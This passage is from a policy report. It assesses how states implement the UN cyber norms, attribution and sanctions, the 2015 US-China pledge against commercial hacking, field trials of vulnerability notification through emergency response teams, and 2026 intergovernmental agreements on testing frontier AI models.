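The number depends heavily on what Pawlak counted. He included any measure that served the aims of a norm, whether or not it was adopted with the norm in mind. A law that makes electricity companies report intrusions would therefore count towards the norm of protecting one's own infrastructure. He left out the national laws of EU member states, and says he did not set out to give a definitive assessment of compliance.

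He found the strongest match on protecting critical infrastructure, and where legislation defines duties and gives somebody the power to enforce them. The EU had implemented the norms that call for action more readily than those that call for restraint. Its laws and policies rarely mentioned the UN norms.

The study therefore shows that European law fits the norms, but not that legislators passed it because of them. Pawlak distinguishes states that adopt or adapt an international norm from states that already had the practice and wrote it into the norm. The EU's main cybersecurity directive looks more like the second case. The European Commission proposed the first version of the directive in February 2013, more than two years before the norms existed, yet the EU cited the cooperation bodies under the directive when it told the plenary how it implements the norms.

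To show that the norms had an effect, a researcher would need either drafting records in which officials changed a law to match a norm, or a comparison group of similar countries that never accepted the norms. No such group exists, because the General Assembly endorsed the norms on behalf of all countries at once.

Pawlak also recommends that the EU connect its laws to the norms more openly, and notes that mapping them can help answer Russia's side of the UN debate. That aim is legitimate for a policy study, but it gives him some reason to be generous in what he counts as implementation. If the EU follows his advice, more laws and policies will mention the norms even if computers are no safer.

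Other governments have published less. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations issued a checklist in February 2025, and the African Union is drafting guidelines. Pawlak found that only Czechia had published its answers to UNIDIR's survey on implementing the norms, though Canada told the plenary it had recently done so. Italy counted its national evaluation and certification centre as carrying out the supply-chain norm, so states can also use certificates of the kind covered by the CCRA as evidence of their good conduct.

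### Naming the culprit

Governments also use the norms to justify accusations. In September 2022, Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran over a cyberattack that had shut down government websites and services. The White House supported Albania and said that Iran had disregarded the norm against damaging critical infrastructure. The White House could have condemned the attack without the norm, but the norm allowed it to cite a rule that Iran's government had accepted.

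States can use the territory norm to object to a cyber operation without having to prove that a government ordered it. In July 2021 the United States and Britain blamed hackers linked to China's security ministry for a campaign against Microsoft's email servers. The EU said only that the activity came from Chinese territory and urged China not to let its territory be used in this way. All EU members could therefore object together.

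States have continued to issue joint condemnations. Romania told the July plenary that on 13 July it had joined other EU members and allies in condemning operations by groups under Russian control. At the closing meeting, Ukraine defended public accusations and sanctions as a joint protest against behaviour that makes everyone less secure.

The protests don't seem to have changed the main target's behaviour. In July 2020 the EU imposed its first cyber sanctions, on six people and three organisations, including the Russian military unit behind the attacks on Ukraine's grid. The American charges followed three months later. In April 2022 investigators again found the unit's software in Ukrainian substations, but defenders stopped it in time. In October 2022, according to the security company Mandiant, the unit caused a power cut. This is a hard test of sanctions, because a travel ban on some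 of its officers is unlikely to deter a government that is already shelling a country. Sanctions might work better on a government with more to lose.

Third countries also have trouble judging the accusations, because accusers choose which attacks to publicise and hold back much of their evidence to protect their sources. Cuba said that politically motivated false accusations underlie many hostile measures against states. The EU in effect replied to such suspicions by describing its procedure. Members first build a shared picture of the incident from their own agencies and emergency teams, and any response should be proportionate to the incident's effects. This guards against hasty mistakes, but it will not persuade a government that distrusts all 27 members.

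### The American-Chinese pledge on commercial theft

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to benefit its own companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. Though separate from the UN norms, it was equally voluntary. Private companies were already counting such theft, which allows a rare comparison of behaviour before and after the pledge.

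The best-known counts come from *Red Line Drawn* (2016), in which the security company FireEye reviewed 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. Active intrusions fell from around 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Some people took this as proof that the pledge had worked.

But FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. If intrusions had held at 60 a month until June 2014 and then fallen by the same percentage every month to reach ten in May 2016, there would have been about 19 in September 2015. Around four-fifths of the fall (41 of 50) would therefore have come before the two presidents met. The real figures were less smooth, and FireEye said the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, which would still be before the announcement.

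American pressure fits the timing better. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies, and in August 2015 newspapers reported that it was preparing sanctions. China may have reduced its hacking to avoid sanctions and then signed a pledge that described what it was already doing. In that case the pledge was partly a result of the decline, although negotiations can also change behaviour before anyone signs.

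Changes inside China are another possible cause. Xi was fighting corruption in the armed forces, where some hackers reportedly sold their services on the side, and he reorganised the military's cyber units at the end of 2015. The reorganisation came too late to start the decline but may have prolonged it.

FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected. If China moved the work from easily detected military units to more careful civilian spies, the count would have fallen more than the theft did. Later American charges give this explanation some support. In December 2018, prosecutors accused two Chinese hackers of working with China's security ministry to break into companies through the firms that managed their computer systems. They said the campaign began in about 2014, just as FireEye's count was starting to fall.

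The pledge did not hold for long. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempted intrusions into American technology and drug companies starting the day after the announcement. The two governments reaffirmed the pledge in 2017, but in November 2018, during their trade dispute, a senior official of the US National Security Agency said China was well beyond the bounds of the pledge. China denied stealing trade secrets.

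Chinese commercial hacking probably did fall for a few years. The threat of sanctions probably caused much of the decline, with the pledge helping a little by making clear to both sides which behaviour would trigger them. That is still better than any recorded result of the UN norms, which cover far more and have no comparable threat behind them.

### What the norms are good for

The Netherlands told the plenary that the norms create mutual expectations, and Switzerland said they let other states assess a government's conduct. Defenders of the norms mostly don't claim that states obey them automatically, but the norms are useful in a dispute because a state that has accepted a standard has to deny the facts or explain why the standard doesn't apply. When Russia replied to Ukraine in July, it denied the facts and then accused Ukraine of breaking the same norms.

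Small states gave more practical reasons. Ransomware encrypted Tonga's national health information system in 2025, and the country credited partners who helped in the spirit of the assistance norm. Kiribati, with about 220,000 people, was identifying its critical infrastructure for the first time. For such countries the norms are partly a list of things to build and a basis for asking donors to help. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) links €140 million in cybersecurity aid to the international rules in *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session*, but doesn't say how much of that money the EU would have spent anyway.

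Critics have a strong point about verification. Vanuatu, which supports the norms, asked the plenary what they require in practice and "how do we know they are being met?" The unfinished checklist could answer this for some norms, since outsiders can see whether a country has an emergency team or a procedure for reporting flaws. The UN also keeps a directory of official contacts for incidents. But outsiders can learn little from a checklist about whether a government has planted code in a neighbour's power stations. Russia has published a review of how its national laws comply with the norms. Such a review can be accurate about the laws and still leave out what military hackers do abroad.

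Breaches of the norms have had some consequences, despite complaints that they have none. Russian officers face charges and sanctions, and Iran lost its embassy in Albania. But individual governments imposed these penalties, mostly on states that were already their adversaries, and could have done so without any norms. A state that has powerful friends, or is careful enough to avoid being identified, may face no penalty.

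### The argument over a treaty

Russia has long wanted a binding convention on information security. In December 2024 it circulated an updated outline with six co-sponsors: Belarus, Cuba, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. NAIIS (2026), a Russian association that takes part in the talks, calls movement towards binding obligations the Global Mechanism's most important function. It thinks such obligations could also help protect supply chains and limit the spread of malicious software.

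Cuba made the fullest case for a treaty in the July debate on norms. It argued that voluntary norms depend on each state's political will and that not every state took part in the expert groups that wrote them. It wanted legal obligations with permanent monitoring. Iran and China asked for additional norms instead. China's list included data security, supply chains and safeguards for frontier AI models, and Iran's included the accountability of private companies.

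Only those three made new rules their main demand in the afternoon's 35 statements on norms. Most of the other speakers wanted to apply the existing rules first. Brazil saw no conflict between applying existing rules and making new ones, as long as there was consensus, and warned that states were already shaping rules in smaller groups outside the UN.

Ukraine replied to the treaty's supporters that Russia breaches the UN Charter even though it is legally binding. Israel added that a treaty would be premature because states don't yet agree on the key concepts. Both points are fair, but Ukraine's proves less than it seems to, since some states follow binding law partly because it is binding. Pawlak found that within the EU the norms fared best where enforceable law backed them. However, the EU has courts and regulators to enforce its law, while Russia can veto any action against itself in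 the UN Security Council.

Monitoring would be the hard part of any treaty. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but an attack program fits on a memory stick, looks much like the tools that defenders use, and may be useless once its owner reveals it. Cuba suggested starting from an existing index of national cybersecurity, but that would mainly measure defences and institutions, so its proposal would have the same problem as the voluntary checklist.

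Supporters of the existing norms have called for implementation for ten years, but their own proposals for accountability remain modest. Portugal spoke of moving eventually to a formal system of mutual accountability, while the Netherlands proposed that states voluntarily report on themselves. Neither would have caught the attacks on Ukraine's grid. Even these proposals need consensus. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* points out that the old divide has simply moved into a permanent forum, where the consensus rule gives each state a great deal of power to block.

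Some governments also distrust Russia's motives, and the separate UN convention on cybercrime helps explain why. That treaty deals with crimes such as hacking and fraud, not with how states treat each other. Russia started the negotiations and wanted the treaty to also cover "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities", according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. It didn't get this and now plans to ratify the treaty with reservations. UN members will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating an additional protocol. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees this as another opportunity for Russia to pursue control over information. The UN can therefore produce a binding treaty on a digital subject, but the state that asked for it may still decide which parts to accept.

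## Records and experiments on cooperation between emergency response teams

Warning owners that their computers are vulnerable gets some of them to fix the problem. In two randomised trials, direct emails raised the share of network operators who started repairs within a week or two by as much as 11 to 13 percentage points. Warnings sent through national emergency response teams had less consistent results. None of the trials counted break-ins, so they do not show whether faster repairs prevented any. Still, the evidence for warnings is stronger than the evidence for product certificates or the UN norms.

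### How a warning reaches the owner of a machine

*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) separates two tasks that people often confuse. Disclosure means telling a vendor, or perhaps a handful of vendors, about a new flaw so that they can write a fix. Notification means telling the owners of machines, who can be thousands of strangers, that they are still exposed to a known flaw.

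In April 2014 the security firm Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let outsiders read parts of a web server's memory, including passwords and keys. According to the timeline in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, the firm told Finland's national emergency response team on 3 April, and the team told OpenSSL's developers on 7 April. Google had reported the same flaw to the developers on 1 April. Once the developers knew that two groups had found it independently, they released a fix the same day.

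Notification usually takes more steps. Suppose a Dutch researcher scans the internet and finds an unprotected controller at a Polish waterworks. The scan reveals only an internet address. Public registers show which network operator runs that block of addresses and usually give an email address for complaints. The researcher can write to the operator, to Poland's national team, or to the Dutch team, which can pass the report to its Polish colleagues. The Polish team forwards the report to the operator, the operator works out which customer uses the address, and the customer has to find someone who can change the controller's settings.

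Hardly anyone in this chain can force the next person to act. The Dutch team has no authority in Poland, and the Polish team can usually only advise, although EU regulators can order companies in essential sectors to fix serious weaknesses. The operator can disconnect a customer if the contract allows it, but may lose their business. Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Curtain*, interviewed companies that host websites and found that they often treat flaws in a site as the customer's problem.

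Losses compound along the chain. If each of four handovers succeeds 70% of the time, only about 24% (0.7⁴) of reports reach someone who can make the repair.

### The networks between teams

National teams know whom to contact abroad largely through professional networks such as the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). It was founded in 1990, two years after a worm disabled much of the early internet and administrators found they had no agreed way to warn each other. FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how widely they may share a message. Only the people in the exchange may see a message labeled "red", while anyone may see one labeled "clear". No law enforces the labels, but a team that ignores them is likely to receive fewer messages.

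Asia-Pacific teams founded a regional network, APCERT, in 2003. Its members include teams from mainland China, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, and they practise together every year on a simulated attack. In Europe, a 2016 directive created the CSIRTs Network, which brings together the EU's national teams and CERT-EU. EU law requires each member state to have a team. The directive that replaced the 2016 one also requires companies in essential sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.

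The United Nations opened a global directory of national contacts in May 2024. Each state can name a diplomat and a technical expert, so a government that traces an attack to another country knows whom to ask. The contact has no obligation to give a useful answer. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) records repeated calls to make the directory operational, so delegations evidently didn't think it was in regular use. According to NAIIS, Russia particularly emphasized improving it at the July plenary.

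### The Heartbleed trial

Almost three weeks after the Heartbleed fix came out, Durumeric and his co-authors still found 588,686 vulnerable machines. They excluded devices that owners probably couldn't patch, and addresses belonging to two organisations that didn't manage the machines themselves. This left about 150,000 machines and 4,600 network contacts.

The researchers randomly divided the contacts into two groups. They emailed the first group on 28 April and used the second as a control until emailing it on 7 May. Each email listed the vulnerable machines and linked to a repair guide.

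After one day, 20.6% of the first group had started patching, compared with 10.8% of the second. After eight days, the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. The first group's rate was then 47% higher, a difference far too large to be chance in groups of this size. The second group caught up once it received its emails, and both levelled off at around 57%.

The researchers counted an operator as having started once it had fixed one machine on its list, so the percentages overstate how many machines became safe. The trial mainly shows that warnings speed up repairs. Since everyone had received an email by 7 May, nobody knows how many operators would eventually have acted without one.

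All seventeen operators who answered a short survey already knew about Heartbleed and had tried to deal with it, but many had missed some machines or did not control them directly. The email probably helped by listing addresses rather than by reporting the flaw. Most recipients never replied, but 59% of those who didn't had done some patching within three weeks.

### Direct warnings or national teams

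The Heartbleed emails went straight to network operators. *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested whether sending warnings through national teams would work better. It covered three problems: industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach, machines whose firewalls blocked outsiders on the older type of internet address but not the newer one, and servers that attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic.

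The researchers randomly assigned how operators would be notified. They emailed some directly. For others, they wrote to the national team in the operator's country or asked US-CERT, the American team, to pass the information to its counterparts abroad. Two days later, 9.8% of operators with firewall gaps had begun repairs after a detailed direct email, compared with 3.1% when the report went to the national team and 1.4% when it went to US-CERT. For industrial control systems, the figures were 6.8%, 1.7% and 1.0%.

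Direct emails did better than reports sent through national teams, both after two days and over the full two weeks. The two-week comparison is fairer to national teams, which need time to check and forward a report. Operators in the US-CERT group did no better than those who received no warning. The researchers suspected that US-CERT had forwarded nothing, and one national team that should have heard from US-CERT said it had not.

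The best method led at most 18% of operators to fix anything, and most of those who acted fixed only some of their machines. A second email a month later made no difference. No message had a significant effect on the traffic amplifiers, perhaps because their operators had ignored earlier warnings.

Chen and van der Ham-de Vos's review lists 57% of the Heartbleed problem as mitigated, compared with up to 18% in the 2016 trial. Both totals include operators who would have acted anyway, so the threefold difference overstates how much more effective the Heartbleed warnings were. Many more operators were already patching Heartbleed because it was famous. The best emails in 2016 raised mitigation by about 11 percentage points compared with unwarned operators, almost as much as the Heartbleed emails did in eight days.

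The comparison with national teams has some weaknesses. The researchers contacted only 32 teams about firewalls and 29 about industrial systems, so a few diligent or idle teams could shift the result. The firewall test also had no true control group, because the researchers felt obliged to warn everyone before a related study came out. They used repair rates from the 25 days before the emails as a baseline instead.

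A second trial that year, run from a German university, had more favorable results for intermediaries. The researchers found 44,790 vulnerable websites. Nearly all had known flaws in the publishing software WordPress, and 925 had flaws specific to the site. The researchers randomly assigned the sites to a control group or to one of four groups that differed in who received the warning. In one group, the warnings went to 20 national and regional teams, to FIRST, and to Ops-T, a closed community of network operators. The table shows the share of sites fixed after about a month.

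| Who received the warning | WordPress flaws | Site-specific flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Standard addresses at the site | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Registered owner of the domain | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| Hosting provider | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Emergency teams and trusted groups | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| Nobody (control) | 23.3% | 2.2% |

When warnings about WordPress flaws went through the response teams and trusted groups, about 225 more sites out of 8,773 were fixed than when no warning was sent. The gain was proportionally larger for site-specific flaws, but each experimental group had only 185 sites with such flaws, and a single repair to a shared script fixed nine of them, none in the control group.

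Direct contact worked less well here partly because the owners of small websites are hard to reach. For half of the WordPress sites that the researchers wrote to at standard addresses, every email bounced. Of the 20 emergency teams, 18 responded, but ten of those never opened a report. Ops-T alone accounted for about half of the site-specific reports that anyone opened through this route, so a researcher without access to the Ops-T community would have had worse results.

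Both trials suggest that national teams vary widely around their average, with some forwarding reports diligently and others doing nothing. The trials are old, but *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026), a study of 129 shipping and port organisations, still cites them as the evidence on large-scale warnings.

### A campaign run through national teams

*Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) reports the largest repair figures. In early 2017, its researchers found about 382,000 domain names whose servers accepted changes from anyone, so an attacker could have redirected a bank's visitors to a fake site. They sent the details to national and other emergency teams in several rounds until April 2018. By the end, 98% of the domains and 54% of the servers were safe, which the researchers attribute to their notification campaigns.

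Credit for the repairs is hard to assign. A single Japanese network hosted the servers for 95% of the domains. The researchers told Japan's national team first, and the number of vulnerable domains had fallen to about 43,000 before their main campaign began. Roughly nine-tenths of the repairs therefore came before that campaign, mostly in one country, and there was no control group. The Japanese team may well have caused these early repairs, but it could not get details from the operators.

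In the next round, the researchers compared 44 teams they notified with 36 they did not. In the notified teams' networks, 20.4% of vulnerable servers were fixed, compared with 19.2% in the other teams' networks. The notified group did worse on domains, at 14% against 22%. It moved faster soon after the emails, but the researchers had not assigned teams at random. All 44 notified teams belonged to a European community of emergency teams, and the other 36 came from outside it.

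It is also unclear how much harm the repairs prevented. The researchers found no evidence that attackers had exploited the weakness in 2017, and decoy servers they set up later attracted no such attacks in seven months. A high repair rate can therefore improve safety only slightly, at least while attackers are focused on something else.

### Blocking the Conficker worm

Conficker required cooperation on a much larger scale. The worm began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier, and it soon infected millions of computers. Every day the infected computers generated a list of 250 random-looking domain names and tried to contact them. Its creators needed to register only one of these names to send the computers new instructions.

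Researchers worked out the formula that the Conficker worm used to generate domain names and could predict each day's list. In early 2009, Microsoft, security firms, academics and domain registries formed the Conficker Working Group to claim the names before the worm's creators did. The group pointed the names to its own servers, which recorded the addresses of infected computers. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names worldwide, waived its fees.

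The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members. Members had worried about China, which controlled some of the domain names, but the Chinese authorities agreed to cooperate soon after a public holiday. They still kept their own data on infected computers, and attempts to share data between China and the United States caused conflict in the group.

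The worm's authors still managed to update nearly a million computers to a new version, partly because the group failed to register one domain name on 10 March and another on 17 March. The new version generated 50,000 names a day under more than 100 national and other domain endings, and each computer tried 500 of them. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries that ran those endings to cooperate. Most cooperated, but some wanted a court order first, and one accused ICANN of threatening it.

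Missing even 1% of the names could have undone the group's work. If the malware's authors had registered all 500 missed names, an infected computer trying 500 names at random would have had over a 99% chance of reaching at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

The group blocked all the domain names on 1 April, when the new version was due to start using them. A week later the worm's creators got around the block by passing an update directly between infected computers, which they used to install a program that sold fake antivirus software. The Rendon Group still calls the blocking very successful, and nearly all its interviewees agreed, though they were judging their own work and reviewed a draft. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, was more reserved, although he worked for ICANN. He wrote that the effort disrupted the creators' communications but didn't eradicate the worm, and that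 blocking names does not scale because malware writers can always add more.

No catastrophic attack followed. The blocking may have prevented one, especially from the older versions of the worm, but the worm's creators may simply have wanted to make money quietly.

### Whether national clean-up centres helped

Members considered clean-up their biggest failure. They could take control of domain names, but they had no power to repair other people's computers. Several countries had national clean-up centres that collected data on infections, alerted internet providers and helped customers remove malicious software.

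*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the working group's records to follow infections in 62 countries from 2009 to 2014. It corrected for computers that change internet address, then estimated how high infections peaked in each country and how fast they declined. Infections fell by 37% a year in the median country, but nearly a million computers worldwide were still infected after six years.

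Countries with clean-up centres, such as Germany, Japan and Australia, did not recover noticeably faster than those without. If the centres made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time (p = 0.54). But only about seven of the countries had such centres, so the test rules out a large benefit more convincingly than one smaller than the ordinary spread between countries, which it would often miss.

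Software piracy and the general level of digital development explained 78% of the variation in peak infections among users of vulnerable Windows versions. All else equal, countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low piracy, possibly because people with pirated copies of Windows often turn off updates. These are correlations, but a national team has little control over either factor.

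Internet providers may also have ignored Conficker because its creators had lost control of most of it. Asghari and colleagues think ignoring it was a mistake, because about 15% of the internet addresses with a newer and more dangerous infection, GameoverZeus, also showed signs of Conficker. Finland's infection rates were consistently low, and its national team, telecoms regulator and main providers had worked together on clean-up since 2005. This is encouraging, though Finland is also rich and well connected.

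### Why teams keep cooperating

A warning often helps the sender as well as the recipient. If infected computers in one country are flooding a bank in another, both countries' response teams want them cleaned, whatever their governments think of each other. A team that spends an hour on a foreign colleague's report today may need the same help next week, and a team that leaks a confidential message saves itself no work and loses later warnings. The teams had these practical reasons to cooperate long before states agreed not to attack each other's teams.

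Personal trust makes these exchanges faster. One member of the Conficker group told the Rendon Group, "we all knew each other", and another estimated that 80% to 90% of the names would be the same in similar efforts. In the German trial, Germany's own national team, which had dealt with the researchers before, was the most inclined to forward reports.

Personal trust does not extend easily to large groups. The Conficker mailing list grew to at least 300 people, which made decisions difficult, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it. One useful researcher joined more than a month late because nobody had invited him.

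### Where cooperation breaks down

Political disputes sometimes stop cooperation. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, and its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Suspended teams lost access to the shared channels, though individual teams could still write to each other. This may be one reason Russia takes such an interest in the UN directory, since no private association can remove it from that list.

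Some national teams are also part of intelligence or security services. Britain's belongs to GCHQ, and Russia's national coordination centre belongs to the FSB, its domestic security service. An agency that breaks into foreign computers could exploit a reported flaw before the vendor fixes it. Since 2021 China has required vendors to report newly discovered flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and outside researchers say the state security ministry can obtain these reports. Nobody outside these agencies knows how often they misuse such reports, but the possibility gives foreign teams a reason to withhold details.

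Secrecy hinders cooperation among allies too. Police agencies in the United States and elsewhere followed the Conficker group's mailing lists but did not formally contribute. *The Incoherency Risk in the EU's New Cyber Security Policies* (2024) cites evaluations that found EU agencies share cybersecurity information poorly with each other. It predicts similar trust problems in the EU's planned cross-border monitoring centres, which may handle data that affects national security.

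People who send warnings also take legal risks. On the second day of the German trial, a hosting provider threatened to sue the university unless it stopped checking the provider's network. A US law that shields companies from lawsuits for sharing threat information lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November.

Some countries have no national team to receive a warning. Li and colleagues found traffic amplifiers in 63 such countries, many of them in Africa and Central America. Some national teams lack the authority to act on a warning. In the domain-name campaign, about 2% of national teams replied that the problem was outside their mandate.

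### Strain on shared infrastructure

Teams also depend on a few shared services with uncertain funding. Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet and sends national teams free daily reports, lost its main sponsor, Cisco, in 2020 and had to find new funding and move its servers within months. Researchers also rely on Shadowserver. One group in Chen and van der Ham-de Vos's review found more than 3.5 million vulnerable machines and left most of the notification to Shadowserver and national teams.

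The CVE programme, which assigns common numbers to software flaws, nearly lost its funding in 2025. The American non-profit MITRE runs the programme under a US government contract, and on 15 April it warned that the funding would expire the next day. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. A lapse could have delayed new entries, of which there were about 40,000 in 2024, though existing entries would have remained. Without a common number, a Japanese team and a Polish operator can't easily tell whether they are discussing the same flaw.

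Some members of the CVE board responded by announcing an independent foundation to run the programme. In May 2025, ENISA opened a European vulnerability database that it had been preparing for some time, and Luxembourg's emergency team started a decentralised numbering system. These alternatives make teams less dependent on one government's budget, but if they come to assign different numbers to the same flaw, teams will have to match those numbers before they can pass on a warning.

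## What governments have agreed on testing frontier AI together

None of the main agreements on testing frontier AI obliges a government to accept another government's results. By early December 2026, governments had agreed on some testing methods and promised to publish some findings in a common format, and Britain and Canada had said they would explore coordinated tests. Each government can still repeat or ignore a foreign test, whereas members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) have agreed that they should accept each other's certificates for products such as firewalls.

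One reason may be that there is little to accept yet. Unlike certification bodies, AI institutes mostly produce measurements, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completed, and governments have not agreed on what score counts as a pass.

### The Network and its change of name

The main forum for government testers is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it after meeting in San Diego in December 2025. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, an announcement by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, attributes the new name to long-term priorities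 and the pace of AI development.

The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The Network's members now emphasise that good measurement helps businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence. This is closer to the trade gains that officials claimed for the CCRA than to preventing harm. But a technical remit may have made it easier for the United States to stay. NIST, the American standards institute, itself published the Network's list of agreed practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

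Not every government that tests models belongs to the Network. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or something similar, including India, which is not a member. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up its own institute, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation.

The list of agreed practices came out in February 2026. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, by AISI, the British institute that coordinates the Network, members agreed that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain their results are. They did not agree on how flexible report templates should be or what information evaluators should share.

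Both gaps matter for recognition, since a government can't rely on a foreign result without a report it can check. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should provide enough information for others to understand and trust the results. It makes an exception for sensitive details, such as test questions about chemical weapons or methods for getting round a model's safeguards. That exception is reasonable, but it may leave foreign governments with the least detail about the results they would most want to check.

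### The Network's July 2026 guidance

In July 2026 the Network's (NAAIMES) members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026). It mainly advises third-party evaluators, the organisations that test models for businesses and governments, so it doesn't set conditions that a national institute must meet before other members rely on that institute's work.

An evaluator who follows the guidance first decides what the test is for and defines the ability to be measured. The evaluator then looks for a suitable existing set of questions, checking that it is neither too easy nor too hard and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The next steps are to set the test procedure and to plan elicitation, which means trying to bring out what the model can do. Finally, the evaluator runs the test, tracks the results and looks for errors.

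The part most useful for recognition covers how to compare models. Evaluators should always score answers the same way, with the same graders. But they may vary the prompts and settings between models to find the best each can do, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

A foreign reader needs to know whether the evaluator gave every model the same prompts or wrote prompts for each one. Suppose model A solves 60% of the problems and model B solves 50% when both get the same prompts, but A solves 62% and B solves 70% when each gets prompts written for it. One institute could report that A is more capable and another that B is, and both would have followed the guidance. Evaluators should therefore record every change they make to the prompts and how it affected the score.

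The members did not settle how much effort is enough. They describe whether tests that use less computing power count as good practice as an open question. An institute with a small budget could therefore report a lower score for a dangerous ability than a better-funded one would, without breaking any rule.

The guidance covers only automated tests, in which software grades the answers, often with the help of another AI model. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents that use tools over many steps, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people do something they couldn't do before. A government worried about a frontier model would probably start with these. For instance, it would need to test an agent to find out whether a model can break into a company network unaided. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and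 open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for the next round of guidance.

The members also left out how to interpret results, which may be the bigger obstacle. Suppose institutes in France and Japan both find that a model solves 40% of a set of hacking problems. One government might consider that acceptable, while the other might want to delay the release. In Common Criteria terms, the Network has written part of a test method but no protection profile, so there are no shared requirements for a model to meet. Starting with test methods, the easier part, is sensible given how long governments took to agree on criteria for ordinary software.

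### Britain and Canada

On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), comes closer to the language of recognition than the Network's guidance does. The two governments plan to work on compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices".

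That recognition would apply to security practices, which might include how a developer protects its models from theft, and not to test results. The standards needed for it do not exist yet. The governments say they will hold regular exchanges about capabilities, risks and testing methods, but they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

Staff exchanges could be more useful than they sound. A Canadian who spent six months with the British testers would see how they handle ambiguous results and how they respond when a developer objects. CCRA members learn similar things from a shadow certification.

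The partners intend to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Six of the Network's ten members are outside that group: the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Findings about the most dangerous abilities may therefore circulate among a few close allies, while the wider Network discusses methods. European governments made a similar choice when they agreed to recognise deeper product evaluations only among themselves.

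### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, some by video, to agree on a declaration about AI safety. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published its version as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

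The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. According to the Canadian page, the declaration remained open to new endorsements, which probably explains why the lists differ. The companies on both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

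The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the Network's ten members, only Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom were on the Dutch list.

The declaration contains four promises that bear on testing:

- **A common framework.** The signatories commit to establishing one for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They see a role for the Network in making results more comparable, but set no deadline.
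- **Findings in a standard format.** They agree to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a form that allows comparison.
- **A shared repository.** They plan to make it public, and it "could encompass" attack protocols, testing tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests.
- **Incident alerts.** They call rapid alert systems essential and want them to build on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity.

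The promise to publish findings is the firmest of the four. But the signatories don't define "non-sensitive", so each can presumably decide what to withhold. Somebody also still has to design the format that Network members could not agree on in February. If the repository works, outsiders could see what evaluators find, which nondisclosure agreements have mostly prevented for Common Criteria products.

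The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but an emergency response team that discovered a dangerous AI incident would have no new duty to tell anyone abroad.

The declaration doesn't oblige any signatory to accept another's evaluation. In the closest provision, the signatories commit to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The Dutch authorities could recognise a British standard under this wording, but they wouldn't have to, and they could still reject a British test result. Seven of the nine governments on the Dutch list belong to the CCRA, and five of them issue certificates under it, so they are familiar with recognition clauses.

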